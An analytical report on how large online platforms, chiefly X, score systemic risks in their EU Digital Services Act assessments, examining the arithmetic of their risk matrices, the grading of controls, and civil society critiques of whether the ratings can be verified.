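Every platform has to consider its effect on elections, so false claims about an election make a good test of whether the ratings can be compared. "Disinformation" usually means falsehoods spread on purpose, and "misinformation" means falsehoods that the person spreading them may believe.

X assessed risks to elections and civic discourse together. It rated the residual risk "medium" for 2024 because it believed it had partly contained a high inherent risk.

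TikTok defined the risk as election misinformation, which it wrote could affect a country or the whole EU and erode trust in elections. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, pointed out that this definition leaves out coordinated manipulation, in which an organised group uses many accounts to make a candidate or an opinion look more popular than it is. Such manipulation need not involve false statements, so even an accurate rating of the misinformation risk would not cover it. It was also central to the Commission's investigation of TikTok after Romania's constitutional court annulled the country's presidential election. EFF also found no figures for judging when TikTok would consider the risk mitigated.

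Meta treated disinformation and misinformation as separate problem areas, and neither was confined to elections. A false claim about a vaccine presumably counts towards the same rating as a false claim about polling stations, so the risk to elections could be higher or lower than that rating. Meta also reported that it relied heavily on signals other than the content itself, such as the behaviour of accounts and comments from people who did not believe a post. This is a reasonable way to find deceptive material, but it makes the risk harder to compare with one that another platform defines by what posts say.

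Google assessed risks to civic discourse separately for each service, so there is no single Google rating for elections. The 2024 report has headings about fighting "misinformation and disinformation", but the corresponding heading in the 2025 report refers to "misleading information". In the YouTube chapter, Google replaced a heading about misinformation and disinformation with one about content that violates YouTube's policies. These changes don't necessarily mean that Google scored risks differently, but if the scope of the risks also changed, even YouTube's own ratings couldn't be reliably compared between the two years.

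In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) read the risk reports of eight social media platforms and sorted the platforms by how much the 2024 European elections affected their assessments and safeguards. They placed Facebook, Instagram and YouTube in the highest group because these platforms reached very large audiences, widely allowed political content and accepted political advertising in the EU. Snapchat, TikTok and X were in the middle group, and LinkedIn and Pinterest were in the lowest. LinkedIn stressed that its users come for professional reasons and do not look for political content. The grouping is the researchers' own and does not reproduce the platforms' ratings, but it shows how different the platforms' starting points were. A "medium" rating on Facebook would suggest that strong safeguards had reduced a large risk, whereas the same rating on LinkedIn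 would suggest that something had gone wrong on a service where people rarely discuss politics.

Even if the platforms all agreed on the definition and the facts, their ratings could differ because they have different rules for combining scores. Take a harm with the highest possible probability and severity and the best possible controls. Under X's 2023 rules, the inherent risk is 5 and the control grade is 1, so the residual risk is 5 × 1 = 5, or "low". Under the invented marketplace's rules, strong controls reduce the probability from 4 to 2, and the grid rates a probability of 2 and a severity of 4 as "high".

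To correct for this, a reader would need the scores behind each rating and the rules for combining them. X's 2023 report contains both. Even the final ratings were unavailable for Google, and TikTok's wording is too ambiguous. Data from outside the risk reports does not yet fill the gap. Tessa and colleagues analysed 1.58 billion moderation decisions that the eight platforms had reported to a public EU database between March and October 2024. They found no significant change in enforcement around the European elections, although the platforms had described special measures for them. The platforms may have adjusted very little, or the structure of the database may have obscured what they did. The researchers also found that earlier concerns about data quality persisted, which makes it hard to use the database to compare how well the platforms' election safeguards worked.

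Ratings are more useful for comparing risks within a single report than for comparing companies, and the second round of assessments did little to change this. If TikTok puts one risk in a higher tier than another, it has at least stated which it plans to address first, and anyone can ask later whether it did. In February 2026, Liberties and EPD reviewed the new election assessments and found that platforms often mentioned consulting outside groups but did not show that this changed their severity scores. ECNL found the assessments from the second and third years better structured and easier to read, but saw no meaningful improvement in content.

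The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, would be well placed to make the platforms' ratings comparable, since it publishes a yearly overview of the most prominent systemic risks with the Commission. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), a critique of the Board's first overview, found that it covered only risks that had already occurred, although the Act also concerns foreseeable ones. The critique argued that the Board should include assessments of the risks it identifies.

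## Why did most residual risks come out low or medium?

In 2023, X rated 11 of its 15 risks high or critical before controls but only two high afterwards. By 2025, X had merged some of its assessments, and its most common final rating was low.

| Rating | 2023, before controls | 2023, after controls | 2025, before controls | 2025, after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Critical** | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
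| **High** | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| **Medium** | 4 | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| **Low** | 0 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
| **Negligible** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In 2023, controls lowered 14 of the 15 ratings, all except the one for elections. Eleven dropped by one level, and the ratings for child sexual abuse material, the sale of illegal goods, and personal data dropped by two.

The other platforms that Bernard compared did not publish enough information for an equivalent count. Google gave no table of ratings, TikTok's wording does not translate into low, medium or high, and a count of Meta's 19 problem areas could miss many high ratings for individual risks within those areas. The explanations for the low results can therefore be tested fully only on X's figures. The best-supported explanation there is that X's formula lowers most ratings by one level as long as the controls are documented and repeatable.

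### Do the safeguards work?

The platforms attribute the low and medium ratings to their safeguards. This must be partly true, since moderators and detection software should make a service safer. X reported that posts whose visibility it restricted reached 81 percent fewer people on average, and that spam in direct messages fell by 70 percent after it let users limit who could write to them. X also cited a test in which it stopped all the advertisements that the campaign group Global Witness submitted containing false voting information and incitement to violence.

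The advertising test is the most persuasive of the three because outsiders chose the material and knew how much of it X should catch. However, it covered only advertisements, not the ordinary posts in which users discuss politics. The fall in spam is a useful before-and-after comparison, but spam was not one of the 15 risks.

Some of X's other evidence concerns how accurate its decisions were rather than how much harm remains. Between October 2024 and March 2025, X received more than 335,000 reports of illegal content and found about 35 percent of them justified. X took the small number of appeals, 1,952, as a sign that its decisions were accurate, but it reversed 363 of the appealed decisions, or nearly one in five. A low appeal rate is also weak evidence of accuracy because many people never appeal. Even correct decisions on every report would miss content that nobody reported.

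X reported that less than 0.01 percent of post impressions contained hateful language (an impression is one display of a post to a user). This is much closer to what a residual rating should describe because it measures what users still saw with the controls running, although it depends on what X recognises as hateful. But X's formula does not use this figure. X rated hate speech medium by multiplying an inherent risk of 4 by a control grade of 3, and the result would have been the same if the measured share had been ten times as high.

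X's auditor, FTI, had a similar concern. According to Bernard, FTI found that X seemed to measure the effectiveness of its controls only by valid user reports and false positives, and considered this insufficient. X's safeguards may well have reduced many of the risks, but its ratings are poor evidence that they did, because controls that were equally well organised but less effective could have received the same grades. For Meta and TikTok, Chapman and Steinberg drew on US litigation to examine whether the safeguards work.

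### What each control grade does to a rating

The table shows the residual rating for every combination of inherent risk and control grade in the matrix that X published:

| Control grade | Inherent risk negligible | Inherent risk low | Inherent risk medium | Inherent risk high | Inherent risk critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak (5)** | low | medium | high | critical | critical |
| **Ad hoc (4)** | negligible | low | medium | high | critical |
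| **Defined (3)** | negligible | low | low | medium | high |
| **Managed (2)** | negligible | negligible | low | low | medium |
| **Optimised (1)** | negligible | negligible | negligible | negligible | low |

"Ad hoc" controls leave every rating unchanged. "Defined" controls lower ratings of medium or higher by one level. "Managed" controls cap the residual risk at medium, and "optimised" controls cap it at low.

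Under X's rule, "weak" controls raise every risk rating below critical by one level. This is odd, because incomplete safeguards are rarely worse than none. It also means that a team without standard procedures gets no credit, even if it catches a lot.

When controls are at least "defined", residual risk is high only if the inherent risk is critical and the controls are no better than "defined". Terrorist content had this combination in 2023. Elections, the other risk with a high residual rating, was the only one for which X graded its controls "ad hoc".

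To see how much depends on the grades, take X's 15 inherent ratings from 2023 and give every risk the same control grade:

| Grade given to all 15 risks | Critical | High | Medium | Low | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weak** | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Ad hoc** | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| **Defined** | 0 | 3 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| **Managed** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 0 |
| **Optimised** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
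| **X's actual grades** | 0 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

If X had rated all its controls "defined" instead of grading them individually, 11 of the 15 final ratings would have been the same. If it had rated them all "ad hoc", 11 risks would have been high or critical. The formula alone therefore doesn't guarantee low or medium results, but it nearly does for any company that considers its controls documented, formalised and repeatable, as a large platform with a compliance department almost always will.

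This finding applies only to X, since outsiders cannot retrace Google's adjustment for "preparedness".

### How the controls earned their grades

In 2025, X wrote that it evaluates controls by whether they are operational, effective and proactive, and by how it improves them. The reasons it published for its grades are mostly about organisation. It graded the controls for consumer protection "managed", citing documented policies, a way to escalate difficult cases, and training materials that now covered the sale of counterfeit currency. For the protection of minors, it cited thorough guidelines and policies drafted "after careful deliberation". These practices are sensible, but they don't measure how many scams reach users or how often a child sees something harmful.

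The grade for controls on gender-based violence is an exception, because a weakness in what the controls could do outweighed how well X had organised them. X thought many of these controls could count as "managed", but it did not search proactively for nude images shared without consent. Because of this one gap, it graded the controls "defined", and the residual risk came out medium instead of low.

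X also treated its risk tiers as evidence that its controls work, writing that the tiers "provide insights on areas where our current efforts are effective". But a risk reaches the lowest tier partly because X has already given its controls a good grade, so the tier isn't independent evidence that they work.

### Where the ratings start

Exaggerated inherent risk ratings cannot explain why X's residual ratings were low, because in X's formula a higher inherent rating never produces a lower residual one. A company might still be tempted to overstate inherent risk, which nobody can observe, so that its safeguards appear to achieve more.

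A higher inherent risk rating can make the reduction from controls look larger, sometimes without raising the residual rating. With "managed" controls, medium and high inherent risks both end up low. X could report that its controls had lowered the risk to personal data by two levels, from high to low, but a medium starting point would have led to the same final rating. With "defined" controls, each extra level of inherent risk from medium upwards raises the final rating. There is little sign that X inflated its starting points over time. The share of risks it rated high or critical before controls fell from 11 of 15 in 2023 to 7 of 13 in 2025.

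The 2025 ratings have nearly the opposite problem, because X can count the same control twice in them. X described each inherent rating as a "hypothetical scenario" without controls, but based it largely on enforcement data and user reports from the real service, where the controls were running. If software removes an abusive image before anyone sees it, no user will report it and the number of people affected will look small, which lowers the inherent rating. X then credits the same software again through the control grade.

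X also counted controls twice when it rated the risk to freedom of expression. It gave this risk a low severity partly because users can appeal its decisions and because it seldom suspends accounts outright. It then listed appeals and proportionate enforcement among the controls that reduce the risk.

Some risks also started lower because X estimated the probability of harm to users rather than the probability of prohibited posts. X rated hate speech "almost certain" after counting how often it had enforced its rules on abuse, hateful conduct and violent speech. For public health and well-being, it also counted enforcement, including under its rules on abuse and harassment, but noted that it had no direct evidence that such posts had affected users' mental health and rated the risk "possible".

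This difference could have changed the well-being rating by two levels. On the 2023 scales, "possible" times high severity is 3 × 4 = 12, a medium inherent risk, which "defined" controls reduce to low. "Almost certain" would have given 5 × 4 = 20, a critical inherent risk, and a high residual risk. X is right that effects on health are hard to prove, and it would be wrong to treat every abusive post as a case of illness. But X had written that the full effects "remain unknown", and under the formula that uncertainty led to a low rating.

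### Broad categories and the platforms' own rules

In 2025, X assessed scams, counterfeits and the sale of drugs and firearms together under consumer protection. It rated their severity from low to high and their probability from likely to almost certain, and said it had averaged the severity range. The residual risk was low. If X had used the top of both ranges, the inherent risk would have been critical and the residual risk medium. The sale of illegal goods received that result in 2023, when X assessed it separately.

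An even broader category, "other fundamental rights", covered encouragement of suicide, human trafficking, stalking and harassment, among other things. X also rated this category's residual risk low. It did not state a probability score, although its ratings of medium inherent risk and high severity imply "possible". Readers cannot tell whether X would have rated any of these harms high if it had assessed them separately.

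Averaging across broad categories explains some of the low ratings, but not the general pattern. Copyright infringement, a fairly narrow category, was also rated low. A broad category's rating can also reflect its worst part, as when X let one missing safeguard determine the grade for gender-based violence.

The choice of what to count as a risk probably matters more. Liberties and EPD also criticised Meta for focusing on breaches of its own policies. That focus was not unusual, since the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that many of the assessments dealt mainly with users' content. Focusing on breaches can lower risk ratings because a company already has staff, procedures and software for enforcing its rules, so the relevant controls are graded well. It can also lower them because harms that break no rule don't appear in counts of violations.

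For example, Bernard noted that X's 2023 report mentioned possible harm to minors' mental health from endless feeds and engagement metrics. But scrolling is not an offence, so X never suspends anyone for it, and users have little reason to report it. Any harm from infinite scrolling would therefore hardly appear in the enforcement data and user reports on which X later based its scores. Meta barely considered excessive use. That plausibly affected its ratings, but the effect is unproven because Meta did not show how it would have rated the risk.

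### What a high rating can cost

A platform that reports a high residual risk gives the Commission a reason to ask for more measures. Sullivan described the reports as "written defensively" for European regulators, by companies that knew other governments, litigants and campaigners would also read them. Bernard thought volunteering more detail could expose companies to regulatory scrutiny, civil liability and bad publicity.

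X plainly had such readers in mind when it wrote, in 2023 and again in 2025, that nobody should use its results for other regulatory or litigation purposes. Political pressure has since grown. Most platforms released their 2025 reports while the Commission was preparing its first fine under the Act, and Bernard described rising tension between EU regulators and US-based platforms.

X's experience after its first assessment may have discouraged candour. X rated elections and terrorist content as high in September 2023, and by December the Commission had opened formal proceedings that covered both areas. Sullivan suggested that these ratings "may have been viewed as unacceptable", particularly as X had described the relevant safeguards in only a few short bullet points. But the Commission also had specific complaints, such as too little attention to regional and linguistic differences. A year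 later, X lowered its rating for elections to medium. It kept terrorist content at high in both 2024 and 2025, however, so it was probably not set on avoiding high ratings.

X's departures from its own method did not all lower its ratings, although they should have if X had adjusted its scores to look safer. In 2025, X rated the residual risk for elections medium, but rated it low for public health and for other fundamental rights, which had the same medium inherent risk and "defined" controls. X also wrote that the residual risk for elections had fallen since 2024 while the inherent risk had not changed. Its ratings show the reverse, so the passage may be left over from the previous year's report.

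In another case, X described its copyright controls in almost the exact words of its definition of "managed" but graded them "defined". A grade of "managed" would have made the residual risk negligible instead of low.

These slips look more like carelessness than strategy. But the ones that made X look worse affected ratings at the lower end of the scale, while the unexplained half point in 2023 kept child sexual abuse material, one of the gravest harms, from being rated high. The motive to rate risks low is clear, but the evidence that it changed particular scores is circumstantial.

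The platforms can fairly reply that a company with effective safeguards would also report mostly low and medium risks. X added that many risks may be impossible to reduce to a negligible level without unnecessarily restricting the service and infringing users' rights. This is reasonable for a site where anyone can post in real time, because removing all hate speech would also mean blocking a lot of lawful speech. But it explains only why no risk was rated negligible, and doesn't help determine whether a risk rated low should have been rated high.

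X's two high ratings also count in its favour. Bernard pointed out that X admitted to them, and to mostly medium risks, even though it had designed the method itself. If X had graded all its controls "managed" in 2023, it would have reported three medium risks, twelve low ones and no high ones.

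## Does multiplying these scores make sense?

X multiplied twice to get its ratings, first probability by severity and then inherent risk by the control grade. Multiplying probability by severity can give an expected loss. If a shop has a 10 percent chance of losing €1,000 to a thief this month, its expected loss is 0.10 × €1,000 = €100. A 5 percent chance of losing €4,000 is twice as bad, with an expected loss of €200. These calculations work because percentages and euros are measured amounts, whereas X's scores are positions on a list of five.

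Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) examined the mathematics of risk matrices and found that they can give very different risks the same rating and even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. It also noted that few researchers had rigorously checked whether the matrices improve decisions. Later writers have added examples, tested the argument on real data, and in some cases defended the method.

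### An order without distances

Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, uses Stevens's classification of scales to explain the objection to multiplying scores. Subtraction needs a scale with equal steps, such as temperature, and multiplication needs one with a true zero, such as weight or probability. An ordinal scale has neither. The words "high" and "moderate" can't be multiplied, and Krisper argues that replacing them with 3 and 2 doesn't make the operation meaningful.

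The numbers show only the order of the levels, so any others in the same order would be equally valid, but multiplying them can give a different result. The table applies three ways of numbering the five levels, all of which Krisper lists as options, to two of X's 2023 judgements. X rated copyright infringement "almost certain" and low in severity, and the risk to minors "possible" and high in severity.

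| Numbers for the five levels, from least to most serious | Copyright infringement | Protection of minors | Larger risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1, 2, 3, 4, 5** (X's choice) | 5 × 2 = 10 | 3 × 4 = 12 | minors |
| **1, 2, 4, 8, 16** | 16 × 2 = 32 | 4 × 8 = 32 | equal |
| **5, 4, 3, 2, 1** (a low product is worse) | 1 × 4 = 4 | 3 × 2 = 6 | copyright |

The judgements are the same in all three rows. Companies number their scales in both directions. JPT's *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), a summary of a study by Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, reports that 5 of 30 oil and gas papers used descending scores and the rest used ascending ones. In X's case, it made no difference which of the two products was higher, because 10 and 12 are both "medium".

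A company can fill in a risk grid without arithmetic by deciding, cell by cell, that "likely" and "high severity" together make a high risk, for example. X could say that it multiplied only as a quick way of filling in such a grid, but it should then be able to defend each cell as a judgement, and it explained only the cells it changed for crises. Other parts of its method also treat the scores as amounts. Severity is a weighted sum of three scores, and the control grade for child sexual abuse material is 2.5, which has no row in X's residual risk matrix, so X could not have looked up that residual risk rating.

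This kind of arithmetic also conflicts with IEC 31010, the international standard on risk assessment techniques. Under its 2019 text, which Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) reproduces, analysts should generally not perform mathematical operations on ordinal scales. The standard allows for scales that attach numbers to worded levels, but it calls for caution, validation and a careful explanation of any calculation.

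### One score for very different risks

A risk matrix has few levels, so each covers a wide range, and risks of very different size can get the same rating. Cox calls this "range compression". In an example from JPT, every loss above $20 million gets the top score, so a loss just over $20 million gets the same score as one of $50 billion, roughly what the Macondo oil well blowout cost BP. Cox estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than a tenth.

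Any risk grid will put some risks of different sizes in the same cell. Even in a well-built grid, the risks in a single cell can differ by a factor of 100, according to *Safety Risk Matrices*, a UK Ministry of Defence guidance page for people who manage defence equipment. If each probability level and each severity level covers a tenfold range, the largest possible risk in a cell is 10 × 10 times the smallest.

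X's probability scale compresses far more than that. Read as yearly rates, its five levels are roughly 1, 2, 12, 26 and at least 365 incidents. The first four levels cover events that happen less than once a day, but on a service of X's size, most of the differences that matter fall within the fifth, which covers everything from one incident a day to millions.

The scores for the 15 harms reflect this:

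| Probability score | Number of harms | Harms |
|---|---|---|
| **5, almost certain** | 7 | terrorist content; hate speech; child sexual abuse material; sale of illegal goods and services; freedom of expression; human dignity and non-discrimination; copyright infringement |
| **4, likely** | 6 | elections; private and family life; public security; gender-based violence; personal data; consumer protection |
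| **3, possible** | 2 | protection of minors; public health and well-being |
| **2, unlikely** | 0 | |
| **1, very unlikely** | 0 | |

Thirteen of the 15 harms have one of the top two probability scores, so the scores do little to distinguish them. Terrorist content and copyright infringement have the same score, although one is presumably far more common than the other.

The probability score also would not reflect most of the progress X could make, because it would stay at 5 until a harm became rarer than once a day. If X's safeguards cut a certain kind of abuse from a million posts a day to a thousand, the probability score would not change. The severity score might fall somewhat, since 40 percent of it depends on how many people are affected.

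Under IEC 31010, a likelihood scale should span the range relevant to the risks, and each level should generally be about ten times the one below. X's levels rise by factors of roughly 2, 6, 2 and 14. A scale of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 incidents a day would have followed the standard's advice and suited the service much better.

If each level were ten times the one below, however, multiplying the level numbers would be wrong for another reason. Each number would then work like a count of zeros, and multiplying 100 by 1,000 means adding two zeros to three. The Ministry of Defence reproduces a grid from the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, in which analysts add the numbers for frequency and severity. By this method, copyright infringement (5 + 2) and the protection of minors (3 + 4) would tie.

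### When the smaller risk gets the higher rating

Compression can also put two risks in the wrong order, which Krisper calls "risk inversion". Krisper takes an example from Cox's work in which one machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another leaks 10 pounds once a week. Under an American military standard, both leaks arguably count as "frequent". The small leak's severity is negligible, so it is rated a medium risk, while the large leak's severity is at least "marginal", so it is rated high. But the small leak adds up to 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, a week, which is more than five times as much fuel as the large one spills.

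Such errors become systematic when the more severe harms are also the rarer ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain Cox's proof with a grid of just four cells. To put numbers on it, let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high, and suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity:

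| | Severity | Frequency | Actual risk (severity × frequency) | Rating in the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Harm A** | 0.6 (high) | 0.15 (low) | 0.09 | medium |
| **Harm B** | 0.4 (low) | 0.35 (low) | 0.14 | low |

Harm B is the larger risk but has the lower rating. The same happens whenever a "medium" harm on this line is compared with a "low" one, because all the "medium" harms have an actual risk below 0.125 and none of the "low" ones do. Following the grid would therefore always put the smaller risk first, while tossing a coin would do so only half the time. This is why Cox called matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. The problem largely disappears if frequency and severity rise together, because the harms then run from the low cell to the high one.

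Vatanpour and colleagues tested the argument on 12 infections that blood transfusions can pass on, using Canadian data. Severe infections were indeed much rarer than mild ones. The "low" category contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000, which confirmed the point about compression. But the real data produced no inversion, because the risks in the higher category were larger. They found misrankings only after adding invented cases from a curve fitted to the data. They concluded that the fault is real but had limited practical scope in this example.

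It is unclear how badly inversion affects X's ratings. Mild abuse is presumably much more common on social media than abuse that leads to physical harm, which is the pattern Cox warned about. X's scores hardly show this pattern, because terrorist content and child sexual abuse material have the top score for both probability and severity. That may be partly because the scale doesn't distinguish between frequencies above one incident a day.

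X rated personal data a slightly larger inherent risk than hate speech, because its likelihood and severity scores multiplied to 4 × 4 = 16, against 5 × 3 = 15 for hate speech. On X's scale, however, "almost certain" (5) means at least 14 times as many incidents as "likely" (4). The order is therefore right only if a typical data incident does correspondingly more damage than a typical hateful post. That is quite possible, since one leak can expose millions of people, but severity scores of 4 and 3 don't establish it.

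### What X lost by regrouping

The 25 cells of X's inherent risk matrix contain 14 different products, which X grouped and reduced to five numbers. This hides differences within a group and enlarges small differences across a boundary. An increase from 12 to 15 moves a harm up a group, but an increase from 20 to 25 does not, although both are increases of a quarter.

The regrouping even changed which of X's two high residual risks came first:

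| | Terrorist content | Elections and civic discourse |
|---|---|---|
| Probability × severity | 25 | 16 |
| After regrouping | 5 | 4 |
| Control grade | 3 | 4 |
| Residual score with regrouping | 15 | 16 |
| Residual score without regrouping | 75 | 64 |

Terrorist content would have ranked clearly above elections on the original products, but after regrouping it ranked just below. The scores of 75 and 64 aren't more accurate, because they also come from multiplying ranks. But the order depends on whether X rounds before or after multiplying, so it is a poor guide to which risk is worse. Both harms were rated high in either order, so the change had no visible effect in 2023. For harms closer to a boundary, the same rounding could change the rating.

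### The crisis exception

On X's scales, a catastrophe that may happen once a year scores 1 × 5 = 5, and a trivial harm that happens every day scores 5 × 1 = 5. IEC 31010 warns that a simple product cannot distinguish rare disasters from frequent minor losses, a problem that occurs even with real measurements. By rating every harm of severity 5 at least "high", X conceded that its formula gives the wrong answer for rare catastrophes.

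The correction creates a large jump between severity 4, where a "very unlikely" harm is negligible, and severity 5, where it is high. A harm with a gravity of 5 that affects a large number of people (4) has a severity of 4.4, rounded to 4, if X considers it "possibly remediable", and 4.5, rounded to 5, if X considers it "rarely remediable". A single point for remediability, the least important of the three tests, can therefore move a very unlikely but grave harm up three levels. One of Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix, as Krisper describes it, is that a small change in the inputs should never move a risk directly from the lowest category to the highest. X's jump narrowly meets this condition because it ends one level below "critical".

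Rare but deadly events with few victims are still rated "negligible". Suppose X expects a harm once a year at most, gives it the highest gravity and considers it impossible to undo, but thinks only a "moderate" number of people would be affected. Severity is 2.5 + 1.2 + 0.5 = 4.2, which rounds to 4, and the inherent risk is 1 × 4 = 4, or "negligible". X defined a negligible risk as one with very little impact on very few people. It could avoid this absurd result by counting the general public among those affected, which its scale permits but the formula doesn't require.

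### The case for risk matrices

Matrices remain popular despite these faults, partly because they are quick, non-specialists understand them, and people can use them to compare different kinds of harm. IEC 31010 describes them as a common screening tool for deciding which risks should go to senior managers, and as usable where there is too little data for a detailed analysis. The Ministry of Defence recommends them for a coarse first sort, after which analysts can study the most significant risks with better methods. Vatanpour and colleagues think a matrix can start a valuable discussion about what might go wrong and how well an organisation has prepared for it.

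Critics reply that ease of use is not evidence that matrices lead to good decisions. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel, whose study JPT summarised, found no published research showing that matrices improve risk management. Krisper would replace them with estimated ranges, probability distributions and simulations. According to Wall (2011), in *The Trouble with Risk Matrices*, defenders often answer that the necessary numbers are "scarce or nonexistent". Wall was unconvinced because the subjective judgements used in place of data are themselves of doubtful validity.

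For large platforms, the lack of data is an excuse in some areas and a real obstacle in others. X could measure what share of post impressions contained hateful language, so it didn't need to reduce the frequency of hate speech to a score of 5. But damage to civic discourse has no unit of measurement, and a simulation would only make guesses about it look more precise.

A matrix can also avoid most of the faults if its designers define the levels properly. Taggart and Wilke (2025) built one for weather warnings in *Warnings based on risk matrices*. In their example for Sydney, rainfall is at least moderate above 100 millimetres in 24 hours, at least severe above 150 and extreme above 200, and the boundaries between the probability levels are 10, 40 and 70 percent. The forecaster estimates the probability of exceeding each rainfall threshold and issues the highest of the resulting warnings,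 without multiplying any scores.

By contrast, X had to choose one probability and one severity for each harm, however much that harm varied. Hate speech, for example, ranges from common insults to much rarer calls for violence. Under Taggart and Wilke's approach, a platform would estimate separately how often it sees hate speech of at least moderate severity, of at least high severity, and so on. The worst combination of frequency and severity would determine the rating.

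### Do the DSA ratings meet the conditions?

Critics and defenders agree on much of what makes a matrix acceptable. Cox would use one only with caution and if the judgements in it were carefully explained. Vatanpour and colleagues want the results to inform decisions but not drive them. The Ministry of Defence considers matrices good for comparing risks within one system, but ineffective for understanding absolute risk and unsuitable as the only method for complex or high-consequence issues.

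X meets some of these conditions. It published its scales and weights, compared harms within one service, and supplemented the scores with a written analysis of each harm. The method is a crude but defensible way to do a first sort of its own risks, and the top of the ranking, which terrorist content has held since 2023, is plausible. Google and TikTok explained too little for outsiders to tell whether they multiplied scores. They may have avoided the faults of multiplication, but any scale with only a few levels gives the same rating to risks of different sizes.

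X's later risk tiers are harder to defend because X derives each harm's priority directly from its residual rating. At least on paper, the matrix therefore determines which harms X prioritises.

The published conclusions also go beyond what a matrix can support. "The residual risk is low" is a statement about absolute risk, not a comparison such as "terrorist content ranks above copyright infringement". A fall from "high" to "low" cannot show how much the controls achieved. According to the text reproduced by Standards Malaysia, such changes in ratings support only general, qualitative statements about how effective controls are.

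For some of the harms in Article 34, even a better scale wouldn't be enough. IEC 31010 gives "systemic problems" as an example of a source of risk that people can identify without being able to specify its consequences or their likelihood. According to the standard, it is impossible in such cases to estimate a valid magnitude from likelihood and consequence. The effect of a recommender system on civic discourse fits this description rather well. Since the Act doesn't require numbers, a platform could describe the severity and probability of such harms in words, stating what it does and doesn't know about each.

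## Are the scales arbitrary, and can a rating be shown to be wrong?

Civil society groups have criticised the platforms' risk reports mainly because outsiders cannot verify their contents, which is a narrower objection than calling the scales arbitrary. EFF used the phrase "somewhat arbitrary seeming list" to describe the groups of risks in the Act, not any platform's scoring.

Some arbitrariness is unavoidable, because someone has to decide where one level ends and the next begins. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is also arbitrary, since 48 or 52 would do about as well, but the police can prove that a driver broke it because the limit is a definite number and they can measure the car's speed. If a platform never defines "medium", no evidence can show that a "medium" rating is wrong. If it defines the level but doesn't publish the figures behind the rating, only the platform can check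 whether the rating is right.

X's severity weights are arbitrary in a harmless way. The UN Guiding Principles support giving gravity a large weight, but 40, 50 or 60 percent would all be consistent with them. If X had weighted its three severity tests equally in 2023, the severity of the risk to personal data would have been 3 instead of 4 and the inherent risk medium instead of high, but the residual risk would still have been low.

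### What the critics found missing

ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (March 2026) makes the complaint most fully. ECNL read three years of reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, focusing on fundamental rights. It credited the platforms with listing their criteria for severity, but it could not find what level of risk they considered acceptable, or which metrics and benchmarks they had used to judge the severity and likelihood of each risk.

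TikTok's single "Medium" rating for all fundamental rights in 2025 shows most clearly why a rating can be hard to prove wrong. TikTok named five rights as the most relevant, but ECNL found no explanation of how TikTok had chosen them, what harm to each would look like, or how severe and likely that harm was. If a researcher proved that TikTok wrongly removes thousands of lawful posts a day, TikTok could still defend the "Medium" rating by replying that it had already taken these removals into account, or that good privacy protection made up for them.

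ECNL also objected to Meta describing risks as things that "can" occur. In its 2025 report on Facebook, Meta listed ways content moderation can harm users' rights, such as removing posts that break no rule. ECNL wanted to know whether these harms had happened during the year, and to what extent. A statement that something can happen is almost impossible to refute, and it is consistent with every rating from negligible to critical.

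A year earlier, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) had called the platforms' claims about their safeguards "not verifiable". The group is an informal coalition of civil society organisations, academics and technologists. It found that most of the data in the reports was already public and concluded that much of the content did not come from new assessments.

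One of its examples concerns a safeguard that doesn't match the risk. In 2023, X wrote that heavy use of social media may increase the risk of depression, anxiety and self-harm. It cited as a safeguard a policy that prohibits users from encouraging suicide or self-harm. X could enforce that policy perfectly without anyone spending less time on the site, so even good evidence about the policy would not show whether the risk from heavy use was low.

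EFF made a similar point about elections on TikTok. TikTok described labels for posts that might contain misinformation but gave no figures on how many posts received one or how the labels affected users' behavior. Without a benchmark for success, TikTok could have kept the same rating whether or not the labels worked.

The first of two reviews of the election assessments by Liberties and EPD was *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes* (Reich and Calabrese, 2025). Reich and Calabrese found little information on the benchmarks Meta used for severity on Facebook. They also noted that TikTok had put the risk to elections in Tier 1, its top priority, but described the impact as "moderate". The two labels are compatible if TikTok thought the harm very likely, but readers had to guess whether it did.

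The second review, *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), described the effectiveness of the safeguards as "largely unverifiable". The platforms had disclosed no baseline figures or measurable outcomes, and had not explained why they chose one measure over another. Baselines matter particularly when a rating changes. If a platform lowers a risk from high to medium, readers need a figure from each year to tell whether anything changed on the service or only in the scoring.

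Liberties and EPD also graded the platforms on their own scale, from 1 ("very weak") to 5 ("very strong"). On whether outsiders could assess the safeguards, Meta got "very weak" and Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X got "weak". The review lists the questions behind these grades but has no rule for how many bad answers turn "weak" into "very weak". The platforms' scales have the same fault. Unlike the platforms' ratings, though, the critics' grades are based on public evidence, so anyone who disagrees with a grade can reread the reports and challenge it.

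### What would contradict each score?

Some scales make it much easier than others to show that a platform's rating is wrong. The table lists seven scores or ratings, what would contradict each one, and who could check.

| Score or rating | What would contradict it | Who could find out |
|---|---|---|
| **X:** the harm "occurs on X every day" | a day without a single case | X, if its detection is good enough |
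| **X:** the harm "may occur within a month" | cases every week or every day | X, and outsiders who look regularly |
| **X:** the harm affects a "moderate" number of people | nothing, until X attaches a number | nobody |
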